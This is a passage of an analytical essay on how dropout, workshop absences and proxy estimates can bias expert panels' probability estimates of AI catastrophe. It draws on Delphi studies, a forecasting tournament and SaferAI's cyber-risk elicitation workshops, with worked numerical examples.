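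Gargon and colleagues expected studies with more rounds to have lower response rates, but found no clear relationship. Response rates fell by 1.6 points for each extra round, with a margin of error from an 8.3-point fall to a 5.2-point rise. Extra rounds may still lose participants, because the analysis covered only the second round of voting. It could show whether the prospect of more rounds put people off, but not how many people left during them.

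The study also measured how many people left but not what they thought. A long questionnaire distorts a combined estimate most if it makes people with particular views more likely than others to leave. That could easily happen on AI risk, since people who consider the subject important will probably tolerate more questions about it.

### Inviting people back

Many organisers invite people to a new round only if they answered the previous one. Boel and colleagues tested this rule against inviting everyone to every round. They randomly assigned 376 patients and specialists to one rule or the other without telling them about the experiment. Participants knew there would be three rounds, but not that some invitations would depend on answering earlier ones.

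Inviting everyone back raised the final response rate from 46% to 61%. The increase came from people who returned after missing a round, not from more people answering every round. Judging from the participation patterns that Boel and colleagues report, 75 of the 189 people in the reinvited half (40%) must have answered all three rounds, compared with 86 of 187 (46%) in the other half. But the reinvited half had another 41 people in its final round who had missed at least one earlier round, including 16 who answered only the last one.

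The two halves reached nearly the same conclusions about which outcomes trials should measure, disagreeing only on symptoms outside the joints and muscles. In the reinvited half, 73% of people rated this outcome critical, above the 70% needed to include it, compared with 61% in the other half. Boel and colleagues conclude that the invitation rule doesn't influence the result, and they recommend inviting everyone because it represents the original panel better.

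The recommendation is sensible, but the experiment was too small to show that the rule makes no difference. Boel and colleagues ran no significance tests. With 86 people in one final round and 116 in the other, the margin of error on a difference between two percentages is about plus or minus 14 points, so an observed difference of 10 points could be noise, and the experiment could miss a real difference of that size.

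The participants also agreed on a great deal from the start. More than 85% of each half rated pain and physical functioning as critical. When nearly everyone agrees, who leaves has little effect on the result, but the same experiment could turn out very differently on a question about AI catastrophe, where experts' answers differ by factors of hundreds. *Methodological Review on Delphi Technique* (2024) calls inviting people back a robust way to deal with the selective loss of opinions, but this experiment doesn't support a claim that strong.

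### The 2025 Delphi study of AI risk

Saeri and colleagues ran their three rounds in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 (79%) finished all three. This is a good retention rate. The protocol for *Developing a Core Outcome Set and a Core Outcome Measurement Set* describes losing up to 20% of a panel between the first and second rounds as generally acceptable. If the study lost experts evenly, it lost about 11% between each round and the next.

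This is more impressive given how much work the study required of each expert. For each risk, an expert rated the vulnerability of 14 industries and seven types of actor, such as AI developers and users, and the responsibility of the same seven types of actor, which made 28 ratings. The expert also divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once for business as usual and once for a future with "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, which averaged about eight of the 24. An expert who rated eight risks had to give well over 200 ratings, more than in the longest questionnaire that Gargon and colleagues examined.

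To reduce this burden, the organisers filled in each expert's earlier answers in the later rounds. Experts who still agreed with their ratings could leave them unchanged, but so could experts who hadn't read the feedback. Their data would look identical and both groups would count as finishers, so the 79% is an upper limit on the share of experts who thought about the questions in all three rounds.

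Authorship may also have helped keep experts in the study. The paper has 188 authors, many of whom were on the panel. If the organisers offered authorship only to people who finished, it would have been a much stronger incentive for academics than for company researchers or officials who don't need publications.

The table shows the five risks the panel considered most severe, with the mean probability that each would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030.

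| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

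Each mean comes from far fewer than 272 people, so one expert affects it more than they would affect an average over the whole panel. If all 120 people who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities contributed to the 21.5%, losing one who said 60% would lower it by 0.3 percentage points. Environmental harm had the fewest self-declared experts, with 34. Its mean was 12% with pragmatic mitigations, and losing one person who said 60% would lower it to about 10.5%.

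The 95% intervals come from repeatedly resampling the experts' answers. They show how much the mean might vary if the organisers had drawn different people from the same pool, but they don't account for the possibility that the experts who left held different views from those who stayed.

### Whether the means include the people who left

The paper doesn't say whether its means include the 58 experts who didn't finish, and the clues in it conflict.

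Saeri and colleagues report sample sizes of 34 to 163 for individual risks. This range matches the number of people, out of all 272, who claimed expertise in each risk, from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. So the means may include everyone who started, using the last answers of those who left as their final ones. Or the range may count the people eligible to rate each risk, whether or not they did.

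Another result, however, probably leaves out almost everyone who dropped out. The organisers asked the experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most, and 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% centralisation of power, 22.1% disinformation, and 21.6% dangerous capabilities. The paper's supplement says that all 272 experts saw this question, but no whole number of people out of 272 rounds to 21.6%. The only number of respondents between 205 and 272 that fits all four percentages is 213, one fewer than the number who finished the study. The probabilities of catastrophe may also leave out the experts who dropped out.

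The supplement includes examples of the feedback that experts received, and labels the feedback on vulnerability as coming from the second and third rounds but the feedback on severity as coming from the third round only. This suggests that the organisers didn't ask about severity until the second round, although the paper's description of the first round doesn't mention this. If they did wait, anyone who left after the first round never gave a probability of catastrophe, so the organisers have no first answer from them to compare or carry forward. The remaining experts would also have had only one chance to revise their probabilities after seeing the group's.

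If the means cover only the people who finished, and 21% of the experts on each risk had left, then counting every leaver as 0% would lower the mean for dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 16.9% and the mean for false information from 12.8% to 10.1%. All five of the most severe risks would therefore stay above the paper's 10% reference line under business as usual, whatever the leavers would have answered.

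The paper's other main claim, that five risks stay above 10% even with pragmatic mitigations, is less secure because none of the five means is higher than about 12%. The mean for centralisation of power is 11%, and including the leavers would bring it below 10% if they had averaged less than about 6%. The same is true of inequality and unemployment, also at 11%. For the three risks at 12%, the leavers would have to average less than about 3%. Nobody knows whether they were that sceptical, but people who lost interest in a study of AI risk might plausibly have been.

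If the means do include the last answers of experts who left, this problem mostly goes away, but up to a fifth of the answers come from people who didn't see all the feedback. This probably changes the mean only slightly. If the experts who left and those who finished both started at an average of 25%, and those who finished moved to 21%, including the old answers would give 21.9%.

An expert who left could also influence the result through the feedback shown to the others. Someone who rated the risks in September and then left would still have contributed to October's feedback, but might have been missing from November's. If mostly sceptics left, the group would have looked more worried in the last round than in the one before, even if the remaining experts hadn't changed their ratings.

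Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers may be able to settle some of this by recalculating each mean with and without the 58 experts who left. If the data also include where those experts worked, researchers could check whether one kind of expert left more often. Region would be less useful, because the paper's table gives a region for only 211 of the 272 participants.

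People who dropped out are a smaller problem than those who never joined. The organisers could track 826 of their invitations, and 663 of the people who received them didn't complete the survey, more than eleven times the number who dropped out. If the 163 who completed it gave the panel's average answer on dangerous capabilities, the mean for all 826 could be anywhere from 4% to 85%. Dropout could move the panel's mean only to between 17% and 38%.

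Tracked invitations account for only part of the panel. If all 163 of those respondents are among the 272, the other 109 either nominated themselves through a public form or came through the organisers' professional networks. Nobody can calculate a response rate for the public form, because nobody knows how many people saw it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who nominate themselves may be more concerned about AI than experts in general. They could check this too, by comparing the average estimates of people who came through each channel.

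### Fading effort in the 2022 tournament

Saeri and colleagues compare their results with earlier forecasting exercises, which put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Their Delphi panel's estimate of 21.5% is at least 60 times higher, which they attribute to their more lenient definition of catastrophe. Dropout could explain very little of the gap, since even the most extreme assumption about the experts who left only lowers the estimate to 16.9%.

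In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the experts and superforecasters who stayed were almost as far apart after months of argument as they were at the start.

One participant remarked that effort had faded by the time the two groups met. Slow feedback can cause this, and a participant recalled waits of more than a week. If many people had the same experience, the two sides may have argued much less than the tournament's length suggests. Their failure to converge would then be weaker evidence that the disagreement can't be resolved.

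The median is also poor at detecting persuasion when only some people are paying attention. In a group of 100 people who all start at 3%, 49 could read the other side's arguments and cut their forecasts to 1%, and the median would still be 3%. The organisers could address this by separately analysing people who had recently written a comment or changed any forecast. If these active participants converged and the others didn't, fading effort would be a good explanation.

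When experts leave between rounds, their departure can hide a real change of opinion or make it look as if opinions changed. If the experts lower their forecasts but the least worried of them leave, the group's median may not move. If the most worried experts leave, the two groups will seem to converge even though nobody has changed their mind. So the tournament's results are easiest to interpret for people who forecast at both the beginning and the end.

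If a tournament includes short-range questions, analysts can eventually score the forecasts of people who left early, which they can't do in a Delphi study about distant risks. Comparing scores on the tournament's 38 resolved questions between people who left and people who stayed would show whether the tournament lost its better or its worse forecasters. If the two groups were equally accurate, the commitment of those who stayed would be little reason to trust the final medians more than the initial ones. The comparison still wouldn't show whether the people who left were right about 2100.

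### Twenty-two people and many more hours

Fading effort can't fully explain this, because the two sides also barely converged when participants put in far more work. In the adversarial collaboration that followed the tournament, 22 people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the question. The worried group's median moved only from about 25% to about 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.1% to 0.12%.

This is strong evidence that more time and attention wouldn't have closed the gap between those people. It is weaker evidence about the tournament's participants. The collaboration's organisers picked people because they disagreed strongly, and such people are probably harder to persuade than someone who gave 2% in the tournament without much thought. More effort might therefore have brought the tournament's two groups somewhat closer together, though probably not to agreement.

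With only 22 people, organisers can telephone anyone who goes quiet, and they should notice quickly if someone has stopped reading. But even in a small, committed group, one departure can change the median enormously. Suppose 11 worried participants all say 25% and 11 sceptics all say 0.1%. The median is 12.55%, halfway between the two camps. If one worried participant leaves, it falls to 0.1%, and if one sceptic leaves instead, it rises to 25%. The mean would move by only 0.6 percentage points in either case.

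With a small group, much of the selection also shifts to recruitment. Someone who finds the subject a waste of time might answer the first round of a Delphi study and then leave, which would give the organisers at least one estimate from them. The same person is unlikely to agree to spend one or two working weeks on it. The project could then keep everyone it recruited and still have no one who holds that view.

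This matters little for the collaboration's purpose, which was to find out why two groups disagree. The organisers needed people who could defend each position well, but the numbers on each side didn't have to match the balance of opinion in the field. It would matter a great deal if someone averaged the 22 answers and called the result expert opinion. In the invented example, the mean is about 12.6% with equal numbers on each side, but it would be 8.4% with twice as many sceptics as worried participants. The discussions could not show which ratio was closer to that balance.

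## Workshops that an invited expert cannot attend

One expert's absence can halve the mean estimate of a seven-member workshop, though it hardly changes the mean of a large study. Workshop members also change their answers after hearing each other, so the panel loses the absent expert's arguments as well as their estimate.

In the earlier card game, the group gets the right answer only if both of the first two players say they don't have the king. If one of them misses the discussion, the group stays at 50%, and averaging in the absent player's private estimate of 50% still gives 50%.

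### How three protocols depend on attendance

SHELF is a package of documents, templates and software that Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed at the University of Sheffield. SHELF's *Elicitation Record*, a draft template for estimating long-term survival rates, sets out the order of a workshop. Each expert makes a private judgement, sees everyone else's and then revises their own. The group then discusses the question and, taking the view of an impartial observer, agrees on a plausible range and a distribution.

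The group doesn't average judgements during its discussion, so an expert who misses it has no formal weight to lose. If the expert gave a private judgement beforehand, the others could decide that an impartial observer would take it seriously, but the expert wouldn't be there to defend it.

SHELF's developers say that the method needs only trivial changes to work with a single expert, so a facilitator could carry on even if almost everyone cancelled. But that would defeat the developers' stated purpose for using a group, which is to bring together the range of knowledge and opinion in a field.

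In the IDEA protocol, the organisers use a formula to combine the experts' second estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) has experts make both rounds of private estimates in their own time, so only the discussion between the rounds needs a fixed date.

An expert who misses the workshop can still submit a second estimate, but they will have learned nothing new unless the facilitator passes on what the others said. If they submit nothing, the organisers have only their first estimate, and the protocol's basic steps do not specify whether to use it.

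Replacing an expert partway through is awkward too. Murray and colleagues keep the same experts for every quantity in a risk model, because estimating one quantity helps with estimating the others. A substitute who joined for the discussion would first have to catch up on the earlier estimates.

Engineers who assess earthquake hazards at nuclear sites use a third process, named SSHAC after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee. It separates two jobs that the same people do in the other protocols. Proponents argue for a particular model, such as a model of how strongly the ground will shake. Evaluators question them and then build a distribution that represents the range of views in the wider technical community, including views that none of the evaluators holds.

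If a proponent misses a SSHAC workshop, the evaluators still have to take that person's model into account. On AI catastrophe, an evaluator who privately put the risk at 0.1% would have to give some weight to people who say 25%, whether or not any of them came. Of the three designs, this one protects best against a single absence, but it relies on evaluators to give a fair account of positions they reject. They could do this from published work if the position is well known, but they couldn't reconstruct an unpublished argument that only the absent expert would have made. An evaluator's absence is harder to make up for than a proponent's, because the evaluators decide how much weight each view gets.

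### Two workshops on AI and cyberattacks

Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, have used IDEA in two studies of how much AI helps cybercriminals. In both, they described an AI system by the hardest task it could solve on a cybersecurity test and asked experts what a criminal group could do with that system. The estimates date from 2025 and concern older AI systems, but the studies give unusually clear examples of what happens when people miss part of a workshop.

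*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the first workshop, a two-hour online pilot, in detail. The researchers told the experts that a criminal group has a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI, and asked them to estimate the chance with AI at five levels of ability. For each level, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and make a private estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. The discussion was meant to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, and the experts didn't have to agree.

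The second study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covers nine kinds of attack. Human experts gave estimates for only one of them, in which a small criminal group holds small and medium-sized companies to ransom.

| | Malware pilot | Ransomware study |
|---|---|---|
| Experts approached | 20 | 43 |
| Agreed to take part | 11 | 9 |
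| Gave first estimates | 9 | 9 |
| Gave second estimates | 9 at the start, 7 at the end | 9 |
| Counted in the results | 7 at the start, 5 at the end | 9 |
| Quantities | 1, at five levels of AI ability | 10, at five levels of AI ability |
| Combination rule | Mean | Equal-weight linear pool |

In the pilot, two people who had accepted couldn't attend for personal reasons, and two more had to leave after an hour. The organisers later excluded another two for misunderstanding the question. The estimates for the three most capable AI systems therefore come from five people, a quarter of those invited.

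The two early departures seem to have done little harm. Murray and colleagues publish the individual estimates, so the means can be recalculated without the two people who left. On the first two questions, which both of them answered, the mean final estimates were 27.7% and 35.6%. Without their answers, the means would have been 27.0% and 36.0%.

Further departures could have mattered more on the last question. The organisers had split the experts into two groups to keep the discussions manageable, and by then the groups' estimates were far apart. The three remaining members of Group A averaged 72% and the two remaining members of Group B both said 38%, so the overall mean was 58%. It would have been 63% if one more person had left Group B, and 54% or 55% if one more had left Group A.

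The groups had settled on different arguments. Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI that could solve hard security puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real malware development is much messier than an isolated puzzle. One member of Group B wrote that, because of the discussion, they should pay more attention to whether a puzzle resembled a real network and less to its difficulty.

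The estimates may have depended on who took part in each discussion, but Groups A and B differed before they discussed anything. The organisers had put colleagues from the same employer in different groups, without regard to people's opinions. In the first private estimates, two of Group B's three members gave lower numbers than everyone in Group A. With so few people, the published estimates aren't enough to tell how much of the later gap came from the discussions and how much was there from the start.

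The ransomware study was much more demanding, requiring 200 numbers from each expert per round. Its ten quantities were the number of criminal groups, the number of attacks each group attempts per year, the probability of success at each of six stages of an attack, the size of the ransom, and the victim's recovery costs. For every quantity at every level of AI ability, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

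The experts made both rounds of estimates in their own time, and superforecasters led an online discussion between the rounds. In their general account of the method, Murray and colleagues say that working this way prevents fatigue and avoids having to gather many specialists at a set time. It still takes up to a month of part-time work. The description of the ransomware study reports nine experts for both rounds but gives no attendance figure for the discussion, so an expert could have missed it and still been counted as a full participant.

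The summary of that discussion shows what a panel can lose when one expert is absent. When the experts considered whether AI would draw new criminals into ransomware, some pointed out that the main barrier isn't technical. LockBit, a group that supplied ransomware to other criminals, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Anyone thinking only about coding skills could easily miss this and overestimate the number of new attackers.

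To combine the answers, the organisers ran a simulation that repeatedly picked one expert at random, with equal chances, and took all ten quantities from that expert's answers. This avoids mixing different people's assumptions, for which the simulation in *Dissolving AI Risk* was criticised. But if someone answers only eight of the ten questions, the organisers have to fill in the other two answers or leave that person out. They could have used the eight answers as they were if they had taken a simple average for each question.

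Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, reanalysed the experts' individual answers and found that the answers moved towards the panel's mean after the discussion, with a measure of their spread falling from 0.73 to 0.55. An expert who missed the discussion would probably have stayed further from the others, which could make the panel look more divided than it would have with full attendance. People may also move towards the mean to fit in, so the shift doesn't prove that the experts learned from the discussion.

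Both studies lost far more people before the workshop than during it. Eleven of the 20 people invited to the pilot never attended, and 34 of the 43 approached for the ransomware study didn't take part. A facilitator can do little about someone who never agreed to come, but has several ways to limit the damage when a panel member cancels.

### What the facilitator can do

| Option | What it preserves | Main cost |
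|---|---|---|
| Reschedule | The full discussion | Other experts may not be free on the new date |
| Hold a second session | A live exchange with part of the panel | More of the experts' time, and two discussions that may go in different directions |
| Interview the expert beforehand | Their main arguments | They can't reply to objections, and the facilitator may present the case badly |
| Circulate a written rationale | Their arguments in their own words | The expert has to write it, and nobody can question them about it |
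| Take a private estimate afterwards | A number that takes account of the discussion | The others never hear the expert's response |
| Bring in a reserve | The size of the panel | Someone has to prepare for a workshop that may not need them |
| Proceed without the expert | The schedule | The panel loses the arguments and the second estimate |

Rescheduling a workshop for one person can easily make another unable to attend. If the other eight members of a nine-person panel each have a 90% chance of being free on the new date, the chance that all eight can come is only 43%. Moving the workshop makes sense only if everyone confirms the new date before the facilitator gives up the old one.

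A second session for the absent expert has the same problem as the pilot's two groups. If the expert meets two or three colleagues a week later, they may settle on a different argument from the one that persuaded the first group. The facilitator can reduce this risk by reporting each group's discussion to the other, but each group then hears only a summary of the other's case.

The written reasons that organisers already collect may be too short to stand in for an absent expert. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that experts had left 13% of the spaces for reasons blank, and that the rest averaged 234 characters, or about 40 words. That is enough to name a consideration but rarely enough to persuade anyone who disagrees. A facilitator who wants a written rationale to replace an expert's attendance should ask for a page or so, including the strongest objection the expert knows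 of and their reply to it.

A reserve keeps the panel the same size but may not restore the missing opinion. If a reserve who says 5% replaces the 60% expert on the seven-person panel, the mean is 6.7%, slightly lower than with the seat left empty. The panel would look complete, so readers might not notice the change. If the organisers know why they invited the absent expert, for example as the only member who had worked at an AI company, they can at least look for a reserve with the same background.

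A workshop is also likely to need reserves. If each of nine experts has a 10% chance of missing the session, the chance that at least one does is 61%. A reserve has to do the same reading and private estimates as everyone else, so it may be simpler to invite ten people from the start. But the discussion can't grow too large. The pilot's organisers split their experts up because some people's opinions tend to go unused in groups larger than five.

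For most workshops, the most worthwhile option is probably to interview the absent expert beforehand and get their private estimate afterwards. The interview gives the other participants the expert's arguments, and the later estimate lets the expert respond to theirs. This might take the facilitator a couple of hours and needs no change of date. The facilitator should present the expert's case only after the others have recorded their first estimates, so that those estimates are independent of it.

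Proceeding without the expert is reasonable if their first answers and background were similar to those of several people who can come. It is much riskier if they were the only person at one end of the range of answers.

### An expert who said 60% and missed the discussion

All seven experts on the panel give private estimates, but the one who said 60% then can't attend the discussion or be reached afterwards. The other six revise their estimates, as in the earlier example, to 1%, 1%, 3%, 8%, 15% and 30%. The organisers must decide whether to combine these six revised estimates with the absent expert's first one.

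| Rule | Leave the expert out | Include the first estimate of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.7% | 16.9% |
| Median | 5.5% | 8% |
| Logarithmic pool | 5.0% | 7.8% |

One reason to include the absent expert's first estimate is that the organisers chose this expert for their judgement, and a clash of dates is no evidence against that judgement. Leaving the estimate out removes the most worried member for a reason unrelated to AI. Unlike the revised estimates, it was also made before any confident colleague could influence it.

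When the combined estimate is a mean, leaving an expert out has the same effect as assuming that the expert would have moved to exactly the others' average of 9.7%. Most people would be reluctant to state that assumption about someone who had just given an estimate of 60%.

However, the discussion may have changed what the question means. Participants in the pilot asked how well the target company would defend itself, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve its task consistently or only once. If a group settles such points in the discussion, an earlier estimate may answer a different question from the later ones. The others have also heard evidence that the absent expert hasn't, which should improve their estimates if the evidence was good.

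When an expert attends a workshop, they persuade some colleagues and their own number still counts. The same happens if the facilitator presents an absent expert's case, the others raise their estimates because of it, and the expert's 60% is included. The objection that this counts the same argument twice is therefore a weaker one.

Whether to include the absent expert's 60% depends on how far they would have moved. With a mean, including it gives the smaller error if their second estimate would have been above about 35%, which is halfway between 60% and the others' average. Below that, it is better to leave it out. With the logarithmic pool, the threshold is about 22%. With the median, the choice hardly matters, because any second estimate of 8% or more would give the same result as 60%.

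The malware pilot includes a similar real case. On the first question, one expert privately estimated 75%, while the other six whose answers counted estimated between 25% and 35%. After five minutes of discussion, that expert lowered the estimate to 30%.

| How the organisers treat this expert | Mean on the first question |
|---|---|
| Use the second estimate, 30% (what happened) | 27.7% |
| Leave the expert out | 27.3% |
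| Use the first estimate, 75% | 34.1% |

If this expert had missed the discussion, leaving them out would have given almost the right answer, while including their first estimate of 75% would have added more than six percentage points to the combined estimate. The expert gave no written reason for the 75%, but it was probably a misunderstanding, because their private estimate on the next question, about a more capable AI system, was only 25.1%.

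Large revisions like this were rare. The pilot's published table has 29 pairs of first and second estimates, and the median change was one percentage point. Most of those experts were already close to their group, so they had little reason to change their estimates. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, neither side changed its views much after far longer discussions, which also suggests that people with considered, extreme views mostly keep them.

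So an expert with an extreme first estimate is likely to keep it after a discussion if they have thought hard about the question, and likely to abandon it if they have misread the question. The expert's reasons often show which is true, but the number alone doesn't. A sensible rule would be to include a first estimate only if the written rationale shows that the expert answered the same question as the others. If there is no rationale, as with the 75%, the organisers should leave the estimate out of the main result.

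The organisers need to adopt this rule before the workshop, and someone who can see the rationale but not the number should apply it. Otherwise they could keep or drop the panel's most extreme member depending on whether they liked the answer. They should also publish the result with and without that member. This panel's mean is 9.7% or 16.9%, depending on whether one appointment is cancelled.

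## Estimates made on behalf of an absent expert

If an invited expert can't attend and has left no estimate, the organisers can ask another person or a language model to give a probability on the expert's behalf. This is a proxy estimate. It can restore an opinion that the panel would otherwise lose, but it can also attribute a wrong number to a respected expert.

### Four kinds of proxy

| Who supplies the number | The question they answer | What commonly goes wrong |
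|---|---|---|
| A delegate, giving their own view | What do you think? | The number is someone else's opinion |
| A delegate or colleague, reporting the expert's view | What would the expert say? | The answer drifts towards the proxy's own opinion |
| The facilitator, working from publications | What does the expert's work imply? | The publications use other definitions and dates |
| A language model | What would you say if you were this expert? | The answer is typical of experts in general |

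A delegate who gives their own view differs from a replacement expert mainly in how the organisers record the answer. A replacement joins under their own name, so readers know the panel has changed. If the organisers enter the delegate's number as the absent expert's, readers will think the original panel is intact. Delegates from an AI company may also feel obliged to give the company's position, which might be neither their own opinion nor the absent expert's.

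A written estimate from the absent expert isn't a proxy estimate, even if a colleague reads it out at the workshop, because the expert chose the number. The estimate may be out of date by then.

### The argument for using one

The case for a proxy has three premises:

1. The absent expert's estimate would differ from the estimates of the people present.
2. The proxy knows roughly what the absent expert's estimate would be.
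3. Including the proxy's version, errors and all, brings the result closer to the full panel's than leaving the expert out.

Organisers can't assume that an absent expert would have disagreed with the rest of the panel. In the malware workshop, the two people who left early had hardly affected the mean, so a proxy for either of them would have corrected almost nothing. The argument for a proxy is more promising when the organisers invited someone because nobody else on the panel held that person's view, but then nobody present may understand the view well enough to estimate on that person's behalf.

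The earlier formula for the error in a mean shows how accurate the proxy has to be. If one of n members is absent, the others average m, the absent expert would have said y and the proxy says z, the errors are

without the proxy: (m − y)/n

with the proxy: (z − y)/n

The proxy helps if and only if its estimate z is closer than the average m of everyone else's estimates to the absent expert's estimate y.

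A proxy estimate for an extreme dissenter can be far off and still improve the panel's average. If the 60% expert is missing from the seven-expert panel, the others average 6.9%, and any proxy estimate above that reduces the error. If a colleague estimates 30% on the expert's behalf, that is only half the expert's own figure, but it raises the mean from 6.9% to 10.2%, closer to the full panel's 14.5%. A proxy estimate for someone with moderate views must be much more accurate. If the 10% expert is missing, the others average 15.3%, and a proxy estimate reduces the error only if it is between 4.7% and 15.3%.

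When a panel's estimates are combined by taking the median, a proxy usually only has to place the absent expert's estimate on the correct side of the median. If the expert whose estimate is 60% is missing, any proxy estimate of 5% or more gives the full panel's median of 5%.

A logarithmic pool tolerates much less error in the proxy's estimate when the absent expert is a sceptic, because the proxy has to get the order of magnitude right. In the earlier example, where the sceptic says one in a billion, the pooled estimate is 0.5% with that answer and 6.8% without it. A colleague who remembers only that the sceptic thinks the risk is tiny might write down 0.1%, which would make the pooled estimate 3.8%. That is better than leaving the sceptic out but still about seven times too high.

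The third premise is therefore often true for people with extreme views, provided the proxy knows which extreme they hold. For everyone else, it depends on how well one person can predict another's probability estimate.

### How a proxy's own opinion gets in

When people are asked what a colleague thinks, they may start from their own view and adjust too little. Suppose the panel member who said 5% answers as a proxy for the 60% expert and gives an answer 40% of the way from the expert's true answer to their own. The proxy estimate is then 38%, and the panel's mean is 11.4%. This is better than leaving the expert out, but it gives the proxy's own opinion a weight of 20% in the mean instead of 14%, because that opinion enters once as their own answer and again as part of the absent expert's. The absent expert's opinion has a weight of only 9%.

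In the worst case, the proxy knows nothing about the absent expert and repeats their own estimate of 5%. The proxy has then voted twice, which is slightly worse than leaving the seat empty, as with the reserve who said 5%. A proxy from outside the panel avoids the double vote but can be just as biased towards their own opinion.

A single number also hides how unsure the proxy is. A proxy who says "60%, I suppose" may think the expert would have said anything from 30% to 90%. The panel's mean could then be anywhere from 10.2% to 18.8%, and its logarithmic pool from 3.2% to 4.8%. The organisers should ask the proxy for a range and recalculate the result at both ends. This range describes the proxy's uncertainty about the expert's answer, which is different from the expert's own uncertainty about AI, since a proxy could be certain that the expert would say "between 1% and 90%".

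One proxy has little influence on a panel of several hundred, but many proxies can dominate its result. If the organisers of a survey with a 15% response rate added a proxy for everyone who didn't answer, 85% of the estimates being combined would come from proxies.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides unusually relevant evidence on whether people know what others think about AI risk. For questions about dates after 2030, it paid bonuses based partly on how well participants predicted the forecasts of the experts and superforecasters. This method is called reciprocal scoring, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* traces it to research in microeconomics.

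Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. An error in this direction is expected if people rely on their own opinions when predicting someone else's. The participants made it even though they could read other people's arguments for months and money was at stake.

The gap between the two groups suggests how large such an error could be. A median AI expert who assumed that superforecasters shared their view of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 would have overestimated the superforecasters' figure about eightfold. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the experts' median was 12%, and the same assumption would have given a figure between five and six times too high. The error would be smaller for an expert who partly adjusted for the disagreement,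 and could be larger for one much more worried than the median.

Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their opinions, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future because embarrassing feedback was less likely. A proxy at a workshop gets even less feedback, because nobody will tell the proxy that the estimate was wrong unless the absent expert later sees it.

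Superforecasters were better than experts overall at predicting other people's forecasts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. The organisers suggest that superforecasters may have had this advantage because they are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. If so, anyone who needs a proxy for an absent expert should look for someone who has argued with that expert about the question. Being in the same profession is not enough, since it gave the experts no advantage in predicting one another.

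The Forecasting Research Institute found that the AI experts who were best at predicting others also tended to be less worried. The table compares the medians for all the AI experts with those for the top fifth by this measure.

| AI risk | All AI experts | Best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| More than a tenth of humanity dead within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 3% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left alive, by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.08% |
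| Fewer than 5,000 people left alive, by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0003% |

Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, so the right-hand column is probably based on only a handful of people. Even so, the differences are large, from a factor of four to almost 70. An organiser who chose a delegate for their skill at judging what colleagues think, and then asked for the delegate's own opinion, could get a number far below what most of those colleagues would say, so the organiser has to ask the delegate what the absent expert thinks.

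The pattern may not reflect skill. If everyone assumed that others agreed with them, the best scores would go to the people whose opinions were closest to the two groups' medians. An expert whose own estimate of the probability of catastrophe was 3% would have predicted the superforecasters' median almost perfectly without knowing anything about them. That expert would still be a bad proxy for a colleague whose estimate was 25%.

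The tournament's task was also easier than a proxy's, because participants predicted the forecasts of whole groups, and a group's median is less idiosyncratic than one person's answer. However, a close colleague has information about one person that no participant had about a crowd. Organisers could measure how well participants in their own workshop predict each other's answers. Before anyone reveals a private estimate, each of the six people present would write down a guess for each of the other five. This would take about ten minutes and give 30 guesses to compare with the real answers. If the guesses are no closer to the real answers than the average of everyone's answers is, the organisers have good reason to distrust a proxy for the absent seventh expert.

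### Reconstructing a view from published work

A facilitator who knows nobody close to the absent expert may turn to the expert's writing. This works best if the expert has published a probability for the same event and date. Usually they haven't, so the facilitator has to convert some other quantity they published into that probability.

The tournament's organisers ran into this problem when they compared their results with earlier estimates. The philosopher Toby Ord had published a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, but he meant the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which people could survive, and his period ended in 2120 instead of 2100. For another published estimate, about losing control of advanced AI, the organisers had to assume that the probability of building such an AI would rise linearly from 2043 to 2100. For Joseph Carlsmith's model, they multiplied four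 of his steps, at 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%. The result, 13.5%, is the probability that AI systems seek power in ways that do more than about $1 trillion of damage, which falls well short of killing a tenth of humanity. These conversions are reasonable in a table of comparisons, but it would be riskier to enter the results as Ord's or Carlsmith's answers to the tournament's question.

Inferring an expert's risk estimate from their other forecasts can also mislead. Someone who expects rapid progress, for example, may not be worried. Karger warned against a version of this inference in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. He and his colleagues compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the least worried third, and found hardly any short-term questions on which the two groups' medians differed much. An expert's published forecast of next year's AI models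 is therefore little help in judging whether they put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% or 25%.

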